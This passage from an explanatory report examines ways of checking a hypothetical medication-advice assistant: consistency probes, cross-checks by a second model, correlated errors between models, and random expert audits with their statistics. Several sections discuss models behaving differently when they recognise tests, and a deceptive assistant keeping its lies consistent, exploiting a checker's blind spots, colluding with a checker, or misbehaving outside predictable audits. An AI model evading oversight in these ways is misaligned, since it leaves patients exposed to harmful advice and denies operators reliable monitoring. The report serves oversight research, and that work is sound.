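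Inconsistent answers were still wrong more often than consistent ones, about 34 per cent of the time compared with 6 per cent, based on the researchers' counts. Flagging every inconsistent answer would have caught 40 per cent of the errors, but it would also have flagged 7.5 per cent of the correct answers. At those rates, the check would flag about 400 of the medication assistant's 1,000 harmful pieces of advice, along with 7,400 harmless ones. The counts treat each kind of alteration separately, so running all ten on every question would probably catch more errors and raise more false alarms. Most of these alterations keep the meaning the same, and probes that draw out the logical consequences of an answer might do better or worse.

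### Training can remove the contradictions and leave the errors

A developer who finds contradictions will want to train them away, but whether that also removes the errors depends on how stable the errors are. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven training methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself, using 108 models that they had deliberately given faults. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) but usually worsened sycophancy, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs. The researchers explain that training for agreement tends to suppress intermittent faults and can strengthen those that are already stable.

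Training a model to answer consistently can make it more accurate. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) took models that look up documents before answering and trained them to give similar answers to different phrasings of the same question. Their accuracy on trivia questions rose, even when the training rewarded only consistency. The paper attributes this to correct answers recurring across phrasings more often than invented ones, so that rewarding agreement usually favours correct answers. It also acknowledges that some outputs end up consistent but wrong.

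In both cases, the contradictions left after training understate the remaining errors. An operator can partly guard against this by keeping some types of check out of training. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, failures on negation fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent. Failures on paraphrase and Bayes' rule did not fall, so an operator could still use those checks to find problems that the negation check no longer showed.

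### Recognising the probes

A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and were told that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models' estimates were biased towards that side. When the researchers added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias almost vanished in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The note may have just made the models more careful, and few of the leading models mentioned being tested when the note was absent. Still, if a model did recognise a set of probes, its answers to them would be a poor guide to its answers to patients.

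The usual approach is to mix the probes into ordinary traffic, but an operator can also build each probe around a real question. For example, after a patient asks whether a dose is safe, the operator could ask in a separate session whether it is unsafe, using similar everyday language. The sessions need to be separate because a model that sees related questions together can reconcile its answers. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 ranges at once removed nearly all its contradictions.

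This arrangement makes recognising tests much less useful to a deceptive model. The patient's question is real, so there is no test to recognise. If the model misleads the patient, then recognises the test question and answers it truthfully, the two answers contradict each other and expose the lie. Recognising tests would protect the model only if both questions were artificial.

But the model could avoid contradicting itself by telling the same lie in every version, even if it couldn't spot tests. Avoiding detection would be harder for a model that slants its advice towards one company. To pass a paired test, it would have to treat all companies alike whenever it might be under test, which is nearly always if one prompt in each pair comes from real traffic.

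Mixing also does not solve the problem of coverage. A probe can expose a wrong answer only if the operator sends a partner for that question, so probing a tenth of the assistant's 100,000 monthly answers would leave the other 90,000 unchecked. Some questions have no natural partner, and artificial ones can be easy to spot. Paleka and colleagues had to screen out combinations such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Low coverage matters less for detecting slant, because a few hundred or a few thousand pairs can reveal a slant that affects all 100,000 answers.

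## How much does a second, independent model add?

A model that has learned the wrong limit for a drug can pass both resampling and consistency probes, because all its answers rest on the same mistake. A different model may have learned the right limit, so an operator can check whether the two models disagree. How much this check adds depends on how accurate the second model is and how often both models make the same mistakes.

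The second model can answer the patient's question from scratch, with software comparing the two answers, or it can read the assistant's advice and judge whether it is acceptable. Comparing answers can catch an error even when both models are wrong, because they may give different wrong doses and the mismatch raises the alarm. If the second model only judges the advice and wrongly accepts it, no alarm is raised.

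### When two models accept the same false claim

Suppose two models judge a set of false claims. One wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the other a share p₂. If their errors were independent, the share accepted by both would be p₁p₂. In practice some claims are hard for every model, so the errors tend to coincide. The correlation ρ measures this tendency, and is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to coincide.

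The covariance of two yes-or-no events is the chance that both happen minus the product of their separate chances. It also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Setting these expressions equal gives the rate of false agreement, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

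With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the first term is 0.005. The square roots are 0.3 and about 0.218, so the second term is about 0.065ρ. If ρ is 0.25, the total is 0.005 + 0.016, so both models accept about 2.1 per cent of the false claims. The better model accepts 5 per cent, so the other model exposes 1 − 2.1/5, or about 57 per cent, of the better model's errors.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Both accept the false claim | Share of the better model's errors exposed |
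|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The two models can both accept at most 5 per cent of false claims, because the better model accepts only 5 per cent on its own. They reach this maximum at a correlation of 0.69, so the second model can be useless even when the correlation is well below 1.

The check exposes a larger share of errors when the weaker model gives the advice and the stronger one checks it. It then exposes 79 per cent of them, because it misses 2.1 errors out of 10, compared with 2.1 out of 5 when the roles are reversed.

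For the medication assistant, a check that caught 57 per cent of errors would flag 570 of the 1,000 harmful answers and miss 430. If it also flagged 5 per cent of the 99,000 harmless answers, a pharmacist would have another 4,950 to read, nearly nine for each harmful answer flagged. About 0.5 per cent of the answers that passed would be harmful, compared with 1 per cent before the check.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

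In N-version programming, several teams write the same program in the hope that their versions will fail on different inputs, and the system takes the majority result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested this idea with 27 programmers from two universities, who worked without communicating. Their programs often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to ambiguities that the programmers resolved in the same way, and to common design strategies and patterns of reasoning. Hatton later showed that using several versions could still improve reliability without full independence.

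Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors matched more often between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

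These percentages from Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ measures whether they fail on the same questions. When the second model writes its own answer, an error gets through only if both models fail and their answers match.

How much a second model adds depends heavily on how many wrong answers are possible. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority vote scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. Tan and colleagues found far less overlap, with a model from another family consistently repeating only 9.6 per cent of self-consistent errors, but their questions allowed free-form answers,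 and they counted an error as shared only if the second model gave it every time.

Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. Ding mentions a question whose listed answer was B, although all four models chose D. Such mistakes probably don't explain most of the overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities and found that their errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. An audit marked 5.5 per cent of the reference answers as suspect, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by about 5 per cent.

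The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often two models agreed with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and a positive score means they make similar mistakes. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy.

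This trend need not mean that more harm gets through. Suppose both error rates in the example halve, to 5 and 2.5 per cent, while the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The advice becomes safer, because false agreement falls from 2.1 to 1.5 per cent. But the cross-check becomes less useful, because the share of the better model's errors that it exposes falls from 57 to 41 per cent.

Models also grade similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test against the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models like themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

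### How many votes is a panel worth?

An operator might hope to make up for correlated errors by adding more checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli converted the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the k judges on the panel:

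effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would bring this number closer to 1/0.391, or about 2.6, but never above it.

Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9 per cent of them, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.98 per cent of the time when unanimous. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0 per cent, against 71.8 for its best member. On a second set of sentence pairs, the majority vote scored 77.7 per cent, against 84.2 for the best member. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the panel's effective votes, to 1.9.

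Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so an answer counted as an error could match the view of a reasonable minority. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. It was worth 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Kohli also estimates that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but that comparison favours people because the right answer was defined as whatever the majority of them chose.

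Averages over pairs of models can also hide questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose all models fail on the same 2 per cent of questions, and each errs independently on 10 per cent of the rest. Two models would both fail on 3.0 per cent of all questions. With three models, the share that all of them get wrong would fall to 2.1 per cent, and adding more would barely help, since even a hundred would all fail on 2.0 per cent.

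Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports that all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). That is more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen proves that with three or more models, the pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail. The exact rate is less certain because the automatic grader may have misread some answers. The best model scored only 83.6 per cent, which is low for a leading model on these problems.

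Chen also tested the models on 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. When the questions were multiple-choice, there were essentially none that every model got wrong, but when the models had to write their own answers, every model got the same ten wrong. Medication advice is closer to the second form. But models that are all wrong may still give different answers, and a cross-check would flag the disagreement.

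### Measuring shared errors without an answer key

All these measurements needed known answers, which an operator usually lacks. Gorbett and colleagues measured part of the overlap without them, using complementary pairs of claims instead of questions. In one pair, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second is that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The rate of false agreement is therefore at least the share of pairs on which this happens.

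Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the shared error. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks the same as a sensible answer. Counting the contradictions therefore gives a minimum shared error rate of 6 per cent, while the real rate is 10 per cent.

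No other calculation on the same answers can raise the minimum. Gorbett and colleagues prove this by swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair of claims. If both models accept one claim and reject the other, the swap changes them from both right to both wrong, though their answers stay the same. For the same reason, the maximum rate of false agreement is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is usually too high to be useful.

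The researchers then tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families and with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, on subjects such as simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews. The researchers read each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability it gave to answering "yes" and from probes trained on its internal activity. The models answered "yes" too readily, so the researchers adjusted the models' outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did.

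After this adjustment, the outputs of two models both accepted 13.3 per cent of false claims, while two probes of one type both accepted 9.1 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from greater accuracy. The p₁p₂ term fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0 to 3.7. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40 per cent of the better one's errors.

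The share of the overlap that the contradictions revealed varied widely between datasets. The guaranteed minimum covered 30 to 78 per cent of false agreement for the adjusted outputs and 5 to 77 per cent for the probes. Training the probes on both claims of each pair made them less likely to contradict themselves. A low minimum may therefore mean that two models share few errors, or only that each model's errors rarely contradict one another.

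On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. The contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 2 to 11 per cent were false. These rates are high partly because half of the paired claims were false. In the invented deployment only 1 per cent of the advice is harmful, so a much smaller share of what two models agreed on would be wrong.

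### Does it help to choose another family?

A common precaution is to take the checker from a different developer. This does reduce the correlation between errors, though not by much.

| Study and task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
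| Gorbett and colleagues, another type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, the lower correlation made little difference to false agreement. With one type of probe, the rate was 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family and 8.9 per cent for mixed pairs. With the other, the rates were 8.4 and 8.9 per cent. This is partly because two families contained only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixed pairs did better by 0.9 percentage points with one type of probe and no better with the other.

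A lower ρ shrinks only the second term of the formula, which made up about half of false agreement, and the gain is easily lost if the new checker is less accurate. Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of second model mattered far more than whether it came from another family. An operator would do better to measure each candidate's errors on questions like those in the deployment than to choose by developer.

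*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a model from another family was often more beneficial than checking by the same model or a relative, because models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Stronger models were worse at checking themselves but better at checking other families. These results are compatible with the less favourable ones from Gorbett and colleagues, who used fixed claims that none of their models had written, so no checker could favour its own work. A checker from another family may help more with an assistant's advice than it did in their study, because the assistant produces that advice itself.

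### Why agreement cannot reveal a common error

Suppose three judges score a piece of advice at 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. Their errors are −1, 0 and +1 if its true quality is 8, but +4, +5 and +6 if its true quality is 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so we can't determine from the scores alone which case is true.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove in general that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that every judge shares. If the true quality falls by any amount and every judge's error rises by the same amount, the scores don't change. Disagreement reveals only the part of the error that differs between judges, and averaging reduces only that part. If the shared error has variance 4 and each judge's own error has variance 9, the average of nine judges has an error variance of 4 + 9/9 = 5, and the average of 900 judges has an error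 variance of 4.01.

Treating a stronger model's verdicts as the truth isn't enough to measure the errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in those verdicts look exactly like shared errors. Complementary pairs let an operator measure some of the shared error because they add a fact from outside the models, that exactly one claim in each pair is true. To measure the rest, the operator needs some ground truth, such as an expert's review of a sample.

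### A panel that beat its members

Panels of models can still be worth having. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models from different families to check facts about 12,726 products, for example whether a description supported the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Each model used three prompts, giving 21 judge configurations. Their majority vote was right 95.0 per cent of the time, compared with 92.1 per cent for the best single configuration.

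By Kohli's formula, the panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, not many more than Kohli's own panel. We therefore can't predict from the number of effective votes alone whether a panel will beat its best member. Using different model families helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8 per cent, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the panel. For 88.9 per cent of the products, the researchers accepted the original label because the panel's majority agreed with it. The panel was therefore always scored as correct on those products, while a single judge that disagreed was scored as wrong even if it was right. An expert reviewed 400 of these labels and found 12 wrong, all on products where the judges had disagreed with each other. Such errors could explain part of the panel's lead, but probably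 not all of it.

A second model can also help detect errors without producing its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured the probability that a second model assigned to the words of the first model's answer. On a general-knowledge exam, low probability predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did in 12 of 15 model pairings. This measure could therefore catch some of the confident mistakes that resampling misses, unless the second model also assigns them high probability.

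### Evidence of a different kind

Making the second check work differently from the first can also reduce shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write formal descriptions of what a program should do. Two wrong descriptions in the same formal language had the same meaning 25.2 per cent of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1 per cent on another. Using two languages lowered these rates to 21.9 and 5.7 per cent. The improvement was modest, perhaps because a model can misinterpret a task in the same way whichever language it uses.

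Running a program provides evidence that doesn't come from a model's judgement. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged 3,241 programs without running them. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests. The panel's majority was right 82.4 per cent of the time, and its best judge was right 87.2 per cent of the time. Running only the first fifth of the tests gave the right verdict 87.6 per cent of the time.

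In one case, a program had to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For numbers of two or more digits, it used the formula 18 × 10^(n−2), which is correct. Four of the seven judges rejected the program, one after making a mistake in its own derivation. Running the tests showed that the program worked.

Shu also tried using the tests only when the judges split four to three. The test result replaced one vote on the majority side, so it could overturn the decision. This raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4 to 85.6 per cent, with the tests used on only 16.2 per cent of programs. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors had wider majorities, which replacing one vote can't overturn. An operator who can run the tests on every program should do so, especially as they took about 0.05 seconds per program, compared with almost six seconds for each judge.

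The tests were not fully independent of the judges. On the close votes, replacing one randomly chosen judge with the test results raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Simulated tests that were just as accurate overall, but made their errors at random, raised it by 14.6 points. The real tests were less reliable on the programs that divided the judges. But they had an unusual advantage, because they were part of the full set of tests that defined correctness and so could never reject a correct program.

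Most advice can't be tested by running it, as a program can, but parts of it may be checkable against data or with ordinary software. An operator could compare the maximum dose the assistant gives with an official drug database, or recalculate a dose from the patient's weight. Those checks wouldn't repeat an error that models had learned from similar training text. They would still miss a wrong diagnosis, or a kidney problem that nobody had recorded.

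### Slant and deliberate deception

A second model can reveal a slant in the first if it doesn't have the same slant. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models favoured Anthropic in some answers. There is no obvious reason for another company's model to share that preference, so comparing the two over many questions might reveal it. But in Born and colleagues' salary experiment, which tested four models from different developers, every model suggested that men ask for higher salaries than it suggested to women. Comparing those models would have shown gaps of different sizes, but no model without a gap.

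A deceptive assistant would find a cross-check harder to pass than resampling, because it would have to convince a second model as well as repeat the same lie. An assistant that could predict the checker's mistakes might choose lies that exploit them, and these would pass far more often than its ordinary errors do. If the two models could coordinate, the checker might approve harmful advice on purpose, and correlations measured on ordinary errors would not reliably predict how often that happened.

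Training can exploit mistakes that judges share, without any intention to deceive. Suppose a developer generates K answers to each question and keeps the one that a panel of judges scores highest. This favours good answers, but also answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that, under certain assumptions about the errors, the upper limit on how far the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality grows with √(log K). Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of ten raises that limit by a factor of about 1.7. Using more varied judges lowers the limit but doesn't remove the errors they all share. A developer who has used one model to select training answers should therefore use a different one to check the finished assistant, though the second model will still miss any mistakes it shares with the first.

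## What can random expert audits prove, and how many are needed?

Measuring the mistakes that models share requires evidence from outside the models. Experts can provide it by auditing a random sample of past outputs. Because the sample is random, they can use a few hundred outputs to estimate roughly how common harm is among 100,000. But auditors can count only the harm they recognise, and they never see most of the outputs.

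### How a random audit works

For the medication assistant, an audit would have five steps:

1. Log each piece of advice when the patient receives it, along with the question, the records the assistant looked up and the version of the model. Nobody can change the log afterwards, and neither can the assistant.
2. At the end of the month, draw a random sample from the log.
3. Give each sampled question and the patient's record to a pharmacist, who works out the right advice without the model's help.
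4. Compare the two answers and record whether the assistant's advice was harmful.
5. Act on the result. The operator warns the patients in the harmful cases, and corrects or withdraws the assistant if the rate is too high.

Drawing the sample after the assistant has given its advice protects against a model that behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, as some models did in Betley and colleagues' experiments. All the questions come from real patients, and the assistant answers them before anyone has chosen which ones to audit. The assistant can therefore do well on the audited cases only by doing well on all of them, or at least by making no mistake that a pharmacist would notice.

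This works only if the draw is unpredictable. If the operator audited every hundredth answer, a model that detected the pattern could give bad advice only in the other 99. The staff also have to finish every case they draw. If the pharmacists can't settle 15 cases out of 300, those 15 could all be harmful. That is 5 per cent of the sample, so the operator can't claim that harm is below 1 per cent.

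### How many audits it takes

If a share r of all outputs is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs include no harmful one is (1 − r)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one, the operator needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

At a rate of 1 per cent, this is 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 audits. At 0.1 per cent, it is 2,995. Dividing 3 by the rate gives a good approximation.

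An audit detects a harmful output only if the sample includes it and the auditor recognises it as harmful. If auditors recognise a fraction s of harmful cases, r × s replaces r in the formula.

| Share of harmful cases that auditors recognise | Audits needed at a 1% rate of harm | Audits needed at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 80% | 373 | 3,744 |
| 50% | 598 | 5,990 |
| 20% | 1,497 | 14,978 |

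If each audit took half an hour, 299 audits would take about 150 hours, or roughly a month of one pharmacist's time. That is feasible for a company, but 14,978 audits would take one pharmacist more than four years.

The size of the log hardly affects how many audits are needed once the log is much larger than the sample. The same 299 audits would be enough for 100,000 outputs or for 100 million, so small deployments have to audit a much larger share of their outputs than big ones. A clinic that used the assistant only 500 times a month would have to audit 225 of those answers to have the same chance of finding at least one of five harmful ones.

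The formula can also be used to calculate how much harm a clean audit could have missed. If 300 audits find nothing, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of recognisable harm is below about 1 per cent, because a rate of 0.99 per cent would produce such a result only 5 per cent of the time, and higher rates would produce it less often. A log of 100,000 pieces of advice could still contain almost 1,000 recognisably harmful ones. The upper limit for all harm, recognisable or not, is about 1.2 per cent if auditors recognise 80 per cent of harmful cases, and about 5 per cent if they recognise only 20 per cent.

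An average over the whole log can also hide a group of patients who fare much worse. If one question in 200 concerns a child, 300 audits will include one or two children, far too few to judge how children fare. To bound the rate for children at 1 per cent, the operator would need about 300 audits of children's cases alone.

### Most harmful cases go unexamined

Suppose the pharmacists audit 1 per cent of the month's advice, or 1,000 cases. The sample will contain about 10 of the 1,000 harmful cases, and pharmacists who recognise 80 per cent of harm will find about eight. The operator can warn those eight patients but not the other 992. The audit's sensitivity for individual harmful cases is therefore about 0.8 per cent, compared with roughly two-thirds for resampling in Li and colleagues' experiments.

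Random audits let the operator estimate the rate of recognisable harm. If 1,000 audits find eight cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.35 to 1.6 per cent. That is enough to distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent, but not from one of 0.5 per cent. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many audits, and measuring a 1 per cent rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500.

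Nearly all of this knowledge comes from drawing the cases at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the verdicts establish alone from what sampling adds. If experts find ten harmful cases in 1,000 audits, the verdicts alone prove only that the log of 100,000 contains between 10 and 99,010 harmful cases, since nobody has looked at the other 99,000. Random selection justifies an estimate of around 1,000. An operator who audited only the cases that patients complained about could not justify such an estimate, however many cases the pharmacists read.

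### False alarms

Auditors can also mistake harmless advice for harmful advice. Suppose the pharmacists recognise 80 per cent of harmful cases but wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones. In 1,000 audits they will flag about eight of the ten harmful cases and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only 14 per cent of their flags will be right. An operator who treated every flag as correct would estimate the rate of harm at 5.75 per cent, nearly six times the true rate.

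Having a second pharmacist review each flag helps a lot. If both have the same error rates and judge independently, about 72 per cent of the flags the second confirms will be right, but the two together will catch only 64 per cent of harmful cases. In practice the same borderline cases will probably mislead both of them, so the gain will be smaller.

The operator can also correct the estimate by arithmetic. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

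r = (f − a) / (s − a)

Here f is the share of cases flagged, a is the false-alarm rate and s is the sensitivity. In the example, (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) gives 0.01, the true harm rate. But the result depends heavily on a. If the pharmacists' false-alarm rate were 4 per cent instead of 5, the same flags would imply a harm rate of 2.3 per cent, and if it were 5.75 per cent, they would imply no harm.

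The operator can estimate these error rates by mixing in cases whose answers are already known. If the pharmacists catch 40 of 50 planted harmful cases, their sensitivity on such cases is probably between 66 and 90 per cent. Measuring a 5 per cent false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 harmless cases, so it is usually better to prevent false alarms than to correct for them. A more basic weakness is that planted cases contain only the kinds of mistake somebody has already thought of.

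### Letting a model read the rest

Experts can read 1,000 cases, but a second model can judge all 100,000. Its verdicts will be biased, and the expert sample shows by how much. Prediction-powered inference uses the sample to remove the bias:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first sum covers the N outputs that only the model checked, and the second covers the n outputs that experts also checked. f(x) is 1 if the model flags the output and 0 if it doesn't, and y is 1 if an expert judges the output harmful and 0 if the expert judges it harmless.

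Suppose the model has the same error rates as the pharmacists in the last example, and flags 5.75 per cent of the log. The experts audit 1,000 random cases, this time without making mistakes. They find that ten of these cases are harmful, whereas the model flagged 57 of them. The correction is (10 − 57)/1,000, or −4.7 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 5.75 to 1.05 per cent. The operator doesn't need to know the model's error rates. The method gives the right answer on average however bad the model is, provided the expert sample is random.

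It can still be imprecise. The variance of the estimate is

σ_f²/N + σ_ε²/n

where σ_f² is the variance of the model's verdicts and σ_ε² is the variance of the gap between the experts' verdicts and the model's. Here the model's many false alarms make that gap large. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, whereas the experts' own count of ten in 1,000 has a margin of only 0.6. The operator would have done better to ignore the model. Rogan and Gladen's correction would do worse still, with a margin of about 1.8 points, and Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples it is always the less precise of the two.

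A tuned version avoids the loss by multiplying the model's verdicts by a weight. The best weight in this example is about 0.14, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the experts. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive the rule of thumb that the tuned version reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model's verdicts and the experts'. The table applies their formulas to a judge that recognises 80 per cent of harmful outputs when 1 per cent of outputs are harmful.

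| Judge's false-alarm rate | Flags that are right | All verdicts that are right | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 94.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 98.8% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 99.7% | 71% |

A judge must be extremely accurate to greatly reduce the number of expert labels needed for rare harms. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that R² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. Such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels, no matter how many outputs it evaluates. The proof covers every unbiased method that treats the judge's yes-or-no verdicts as a black box.

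The medication assistant is right 99 per cent of the time, so the limit applies to the first two judges in the table but not to the third. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a saving, because a judge that approved everything would also be right 99 per cent of the time and would save no labels.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving on a general-knowledge exam and a chatbot benchmark. When judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, the saving stayed below half, and often well below, except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge state a probability increased the saving somewhat, but not above half when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

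The limit matters most for the strongest models, because no better model exists to judge them. It matters less where judging is much easier than answering. For example, a judge with access to a drug database, or to laboratory results that the assistant never saw, might be right often enough to save a good deal of work.

Choi and colleagues got discouraging results with more recent models. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and a model under test. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit on a text exam, and none did on an exam with images. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the small Llama 3.1 8B, needed about 31 per cent fewer labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 per cent of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, yet using its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as ignoring them. These figures probably understate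 how much the judges can help, because the researchers used a correction of Rogan and Gladen's type. With the tuned method, an unhelpful judge would get almost no weight and cost the operator little more than the price of running it.

### Choosing which cases to audit

An operator can make better use of expert time by auditing risky cases more often. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the operator weights each finding by the inverse of that chance.

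Suppose 10,000 of the month's answers concern high-risk drugs, and the operator audits 5 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of the other 90,000, or 950 answers in total. The pharmacists find 20 harmful cases in the high-risk group, where each audited answer represents 20 answers, and three in the other group, where each represents 200. The estimated total is 20 × 20 + 3 × 200 = 1,000 harmful cases, or 1 per cent of the log. Using the raw share, 23 out of 950, would have given an estimate of 2.4 per cent.

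Auditors can use a model's stated confidence to form the groups even if it is unreliable. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to an 8,000-question exam, on which it got 80.5 per cent right. They grouped the answers by confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample by the standard formula. Sampling equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points because it used most of the labels on small groups.

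Operators who run several kinds of AI task must also decide how to divide expert labels among them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) starts from a classical rule in which the number of labels for a task is proportional to √(wA/c), where w is the task's importance, A is the variation in human verdicts that the AI's predictions leave unexplained, and c is the cost of a label. A is unknown at first, so the paper's method estimates it from the labels as they arrive. The method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7 per cent fewer labels in a simulation, but only up to 4.5 per cent fewer on a real survey. For an operator with one assistant and one kind of expert, an even split may be good enough.

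### Looking at the results early

Few operators would wait for all 1,000 audits before looking at the results. But the guarantee of an ordinary 95 per cent interval holds only if they fix the number of audits in advance. An operator who recalculates the interval after every audit and stops at the first reassuring result has many chances to be misled.

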